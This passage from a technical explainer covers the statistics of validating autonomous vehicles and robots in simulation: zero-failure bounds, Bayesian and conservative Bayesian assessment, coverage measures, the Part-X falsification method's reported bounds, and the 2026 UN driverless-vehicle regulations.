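If the proxy scores in the first group are higher than usual for the area, the formula lowers the prediction accordingly. The best $\beta$ depends on the correlation $\rho$ between proxy and target, and using it reduces the variance of the prediction by a fraction $\rho^2 k/(n+k)$. With a correlation of about 0.5, as in the road images, the reduction is at most 25%. The formula doesn't remove any bias in the neural network that supplies the $\hat{y}_i$.

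In an experiment on planning software for cars, the correlation in regions with failures was only about 0.15, which allows a reduction of about 2%. With the proxy, 32% of the tests found a failure, compared with 35% without it. Coverage was slightly better with the proxy, but the difference was no larger than the variation between repetitions.

The method was also tested on a real four-legged robot, which had to follow commands to move and turn at given speeds. In 30 tests, about 60% of the commands caused large errors, compared with 50% for a competing method. The experiment had only two repetitions. Many of the failures occurred because the robot approached the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. A robot that stops before it hits a wall is working properly, so the test area caused these failures, much as a simulator can cause false alarms.

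Simulator errors affect importance sampling most because its output is a probability. A tester can replay a single counterexample from an optimiser, a tree or a trained adversary and discard it if the failure doesn't recur. Correcting a probability would require replaying a representative sample of both failing and passing runs, since some runs that pass in simulation may fail in reality. In the drift example, a simulator that exaggerates every gust by 10% raises the estimated failure probability more than fourfold. Further simulated runs reduce the random error in that estimate but don't correct the bias.

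## When a search that finds nothing supports a safety claim

A tester can replay a failure to see whether it is real. But if the budget runs out before any failure appears, the strength of the evidence for safety depends on how the tester chose the runs.

Independent draws from the disturbance model support a numerical bound on the failure probability, but runs chosen by a search don't by themselves, however many there are. For example, if the threshold for the swaying vehicle in the section on optimisation were 4 instead of 16, 16% of ordinary runs would fail, because the alternating sum of gusts has a standard deviation of 4. But a search with four control points repeats each gust four times in a row, so the gusts cancel out and the sum is always zero. The search could run a million simulations without a failure, while ten draws from the disturbance model would have an 82% chance of producing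 at least one.

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, trace this difficulty to uneven sampling. A search finds failures quickly because it samples some regions much more than others, so when it finds none, it is unclear what that means for the less-sampled regions.

### A bound from independent runs

The first section's calculation for miles without a death also works for simulated runs. A system that fails with probability $p_0$ passes $N$ independent runs with probability $(1-p_0)^N$, so a claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p_0$ requires

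$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}.$$

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 runs, which take one computer about two days at a minute each. A limit of 1 in 100 million needs about 300 million runs, or seven months on a thousand computers. This is far fewer runs than the ten billion needed to estimate such a probability to within 10%, because a bound only has to rule out larger values.

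Corso and colleagues instead quote Hoeffding's inequality, which they print for a record without failures as

$$\Pr[P_{\text{fail}} \ge p_0] \le 2e^{-2Np_0^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives 1.84 million runs for the same limit of 1 in 1,000. Both calculations are valid, but a tester with pass-or-fail results has no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality. It needs more runs because it covers the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, including one with the variance of a coin toss, 0.25. A failure with probability 1 in 1,000 has a variance of about 0.001. The inequality doesn't take this smaller variance into account, so the number of runs grows with $1/p_0^2$ instead of $1/p_0$. The factor of 2 also raises the number of runs by allowing for errors in both directions, although only one matters here.

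A bound like the one in the printed formula means that if the failure rate were above the limit, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). The formula's left-hand side is easy to misread as the probability that the system is unsafe.

The bound applies only if the tester planned the test in advance. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run passes a batch of 2,995 runs about 5% of the time. If the tester discards every batch with a failure and starts again, the system has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A tester who repairs the system after a failure may start a new count, but the earlier runs then provide little evidence about the new version.

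#### Failing a safe system

A zero-failure test can also reject a system that is good enough. The drift vehicle fails once in 31,600 runs, well within a limit of 1 in 10,000. Demonstrating that limit takes 29,956 runs without a failure, and the vehicle has a 61% chance of failing at least once in that many runs.

*Hypothesis testing* controls both kinds of error. A test of about 144,000 runs that allows up to eight failures would reject a system at the limit 95% of the time and pass the drift vehicle 95% of the time. That is nearly five times as many runs as the test would need if it only had to reject the system at the limit.

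To support a safety claim, a test should start from the null hypothesis that the system is unsafe. The example that Corso and colleagues give starts from the null hypothesis that the failure probability is below the limit. Ten runs without a failure would not overturn that hypothesis, but they would hardly support a safety claim.

#### Starting from a prior

The Bayesian approach gives a probability that the system is safe, but it requires a belief, formed before the test, about the failure probability $P$. The *Beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to $P^{a-1}(1-P)^{b-1}$, is a convenient choice for this belief. After $N$ runs with $k$ failures, Beta$(a, b)$ becomes Beta$(a+k,\, b+N-k)$.

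If every value of $P$ is equally likely beforehand, then $a = b = 1$, and after $N$ clean runs

$$\Pr(P < p_0) = 1-(1-p_0)^{N+1}.$$

This reaches 95% after 2,994 runs, one fewer than before. With $a = b = \tfrac12$, another standard choice for a tester who claims no prior knowledge, about 1,920 runs are enough. With $a=1$ and $b=2{,}995$, the tester needs no runs, because the prior alone already reaches 95%.

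Zhao and colleagues warn that this sensitivity is dangerous when there are few or no failures to correct the prior. Their *conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is at most some engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and the method finds the least favourable prior that fits this statement. With no failures, the resulting confidence in a limit $p_0 > \varepsilon$ is at least

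$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^N}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^N + (1-\theta)(1-p_0)^N}.$$

Suppose the goal is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000. An assessor who starts 80% confident that the system meets the goal needs about 1,730 clean runs to reach 95% confidence that it meets the limit. An assessor who starts 50% confident needs about 3,270, and one who starts 10% confident needs about 5,710. Prior knowledge therefore saves runs only if it is fairly strong.

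#### When the runs are not independent

All these calculations assume that the failure probability stays constant and that runs are independent. These conditions are easier to meet in a simulator than on a road, but a repeated random seed or software that keeps some memory between runs can violate them.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that such doubts eventually undermine confidence as failure-free runs accumulate, whereas a few isolated failures can allow confidence to keep growing.

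A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities: the system is good and fails in one run in 10,000 (49.5%), it is bad and fails in one in 100 (49.5%), or it is bad and the test is faulty, so that every run repeats the outcome of the first (1%). After 1,000 clean runs, the assessor is 98% confident that the system is good. After 50,000, that confidence has dropped to 25%, and the probability of a faulty test has risen to 75%, because even a good system should have failed about five times by then.

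#### Weighted runs without a failure

When an importance sampler finds no failures, its estimate of the failure probability and the standard error are both zero, but neither is a bound on the true probability. To calculate a bound, the tester has to allow for the largest weight that an unseen failure could have. If a tenth of the runs are drawn from the disturbance model, that weight is at most 10, so 2,995 runs without a failure show only that the failure probability is below 1 in 100. About 300 failure-free runs drawn entirely from the disturbance model would show the same.

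### Measuring coverage without probabilities

Testers without a disturbance model can measure how thoroughly their runs cover the space of possible disturbances. For example, a search might vary only the time at which a pedestrian steps into the road, between 0 and 10 seconds.

*Dispersion* is the radius of the largest empty ball, or the greatest distance from any possible input to the nearest test:

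$$\max_{\mathbf{x}} \min_i d(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}_i).$$

With tests at 1, 2, 3 and 9 seconds, the emptiest moment is 6 seconds, which lies 3 seconds from the nearest test. Because dispersion is hard to compute with many inputs, Esposito and colleagues use an average over $n$ grid points with spacing $\delta$. In Corso and colleagues' account, the coverage is

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\min(d_j,\delta)}{\delta},$$

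where $d_j$ is the distance from grid point $j$ to the nearest test. With grid points at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds, only those at 5 and 7 are as much as one spacing from a test, so the coverage is 0.6.

*Star discrepancy* measures how evenly the tests are spread, as the largest gap between a region's share of the tests and its share of the volume. The survey's definition allows any region, but the discrepancy would then always be 1, because a region could consist of the test points alone. The usual definition allows only boxes with one corner at the origin and ignores the sign of the difference. Here, the interval from 0 to 3 seconds contains three of the four tests but only 30% of the time, so the star discrepancy is $0.75 - 0.3 = 0.45$. Subtracting it from 1 gives a coverage of 0.55.

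| Tests at (seconds) | Dispersion | Grid coverage | Star discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 9 | 3 s | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 | 1.5 s | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 s | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The last row has perfect grid coverage, but all five tests would miss a collision that happens only when the pedestrian steps out between 3.9 and 4.1 seconds. A finer grid would help, though each added input multiplies the number of points. The drift example's grid has 153 billion sequences and still has a dispersion of 2, because a sequence can be half a unit from the nearest grid value in each of its sixteen gusts, and $\sqrt{16 \times 0.5^2} = 2$.

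Dispersion can rule out failures between the tests if there is a known limit on how fast the score changes. Suppose the car's closest distance to the pedestrian changes by at most 3 metres for each second of delay. If all five tests in the last row leave more than 3 metres to spare, no delay between them can cause a collision. A black-box simulator doesn't come with such a limit. *Discrepancy functions*, which are unrelated to star discrepancy, bound how far apart two runs can drift when they start close together. *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025) notes that methods based on them can give probabilistic guarantees from sampled runs of a black-box simulator.

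#### When coverage stops rising

For long runs, coverage can be easier to measure over states than over disturbance sequences. But the reachable set may be only a small part of the state space. If gusts in the drift example can't exceed 2 in either direction, the vehicle always stays between −32 and 32. A tester who counts positions from −100 to 100 can then cover at most 32% of them, so a rule to stop at 90% coverage would never end the search.

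Esposito and colleagues therefore watch the *growth rate* of a tree's coverage,

$$g = \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta |V|},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of nodes, and stop when it falls below a threshold. The same formula works for tests. In the pedestrian example, adding a test at 6 seconds to the first four raises grid coverage from 0.6 to 0.8, a growth rate of 0.2. Adding one at 2.5 seconds instead gives a growth rate of zero, although two of the grid points still have no test nearby. A low growth rate can thus mean that the search has filled the reachable space or that it has stopped exploring. A tree stuck in front of a narrow passage produces the same flat curve as a finished one.

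### Guarantees for a falsification search

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence of safety if the tester knows how often the method finds failures that exist. If a system has a 50% chance of having a failure, and the search finds 80% of failures in similar systems, then finding nothing lowers that chance to 17%. But the 80% must be measured on comparable systems with the same method. For example, on the chain-of-cars rule CC4, ARIsTEO never found the failure that CRLFal usually found.

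Part-X tries to attach a guarantee to the search itself. It starts with the whole range of inputs as one box and proceeds as follows:

1. Simulate a sample of inputs from each unclassified box, including some that Bayesian optimisation chooses, and fit a separate Gaussian process to the robustness in each.
2. Classify a box as safe if even a pessimistic prediction of its lowest robustness is above zero, and as failing if even an optimistic prediction of its highest is below zero.
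3. Cut the remaining boxes into smaller ones and repeat.
4. Keep spending some runs on classified boxes, and reopen any whose classification no longer holds.

The search stops when it has used its budget, classified every box, or made the remaining boxes too small to divide. It then estimates what share of the input volume fails. Pedrielli and colleagues point out that it can also assess another tool's tests by classifying boxes without new runs.

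This share gives every input equal weight, so it is not a failure probability, and neither is the count of one in 380 for the drift example's grid.

The guarantee also requires strong assumptions. The system must be deterministic, and its robustness must be bounded and smooth within regions, although it may jump between them. The parameters of the Gaussian processes must be known, and the first samples must produce models that pass cross-validation. The main theorems also assume that the misclassified volume is already within a tolerated limit, and a separate lemma bounds the probability that this is true.

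Even then, the theorems promise little with few runs. For a box with $n$ runs, the guaranteed probability contains a factor $1-\delta$, where

$$\delta = \frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\alpha) + 2\ln n + 1}{n},$$

Here $\alpha$ is a chosen error level, and $p$ is a probability from the box's Gaussian process. With 40 runs, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $p = 1$ (the most favourable value), the factor is 0.72. With ten such boxes, the guaranteed probability falls to about 4%, so in practice the results depend on the Gaussian processes being right.

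#### Checking the bounds against random inputs

Part-X was the only tool in the 2026 competition to report guarantees. Khandait and colleagues give its 95% bounds on the share of the input volume that leads to failure, but decline to analyse them in depth. The fraction of the competition's random inputs that fail estimates the same share, so it provides a rough check. The table compares this fraction with Part-X's bounds for some requirements in the fixed format.

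| Requirement | Part-X attempts that found a failure | Part-X's 95% bounds | Share of random inputs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox, first gear (AT51) | 10 of 10 | 22% to 59% | about 5% |
| Gearbox, second gear (AT52) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | about 1.3% |
| Gearbox, fourth gear (AT54) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 7.7% | about 2% |
| Gearbox, speed at low revs (AT6b) | 10 of 10 | 3.4% to 20% | about 0.2% |
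| Chain of cars (CCx) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | about 0.07% |
| Chain of cars (CC4) | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | none in 15,000 |
| Pacemaker | 8 of 10 | 0 to 0.34% | about 0.06% |

The bounds are consistent with random testing for AT54 and the pacemaker, but too high for AT51 and AT6b. For AT52 and CCx, the upper bound is zero even though Part-X found failures in every attempt. Unless the random baseline used different settings, the bounds are not useful as 95% bounds.

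CC4 is the most important case because Part-X found no failures there and reported an upper bound of zero, although other tools did find failures. None of the 15,000 random inputs caused a failure, but that result supports an upper bound of about 1 in 5,000, which is compatible with a small failing region.

Guarantees of this kind are still possible despite the errors. Pedrielli and colleagues describe an earlier method that divides the input space in a similar way but uses *conformal regression*, which uses prediction errors on past runs to set limits for new runs. The method gives a probabilistic guarantee for each region it classifies. However, the tester has to specify in advance how it samples inputs, and that choice affects how well it works.

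### What the new driving rules ask of simulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. One of the two parallel texts is a Global Technical Regulation, proposed in document WP.29/2026/139. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, proposed in WP.29/2026/137, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027.

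According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to validate the driving system in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and to continue monitoring it after release. They must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system can drive safely.

Simulation is therefore one part of the evidence, and its credibility also has to be shown. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Draft guidance for the two texts, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, explains how to assess the credibility of simulations but adds no new obligations.

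The rules set no required number of simulations without a failure. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, notes that the January draft prescribes no single performance threshold. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the general standard requires the system to drive at least as well as a competent human.

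A manufacturer could still put a statistical bound in its safety case, but it would have to defend the disturbance model and the simulator as well as the arithmetic. If the simulator reproduces only a fraction $s$ of the failures that would occur on the road, a bound of $p_0$ in simulation becomes $p_0/s$ in reality. With $s$ at a half, 2,995 simulated runs without a failure support a limit of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. The small camera-driven car in the unfamiliar room passed every simulated run and failed every real one, so $s$ may have been close to zero, in which case no number of simulated runs without a failure would have supported any limit.

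Zhao and colleagues suggest a more modest use for simulations that find no failures, which is to raise the assessor's confidence before road testing begins. If the limit is the death rate from the first section, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower, an assessor who starts 80% confident that the vehicle meets the goal needs about 144 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts 50% confident needs about 273 million, so simulation saves almost no driving if it leaves the assessor at 50% confidence or less.
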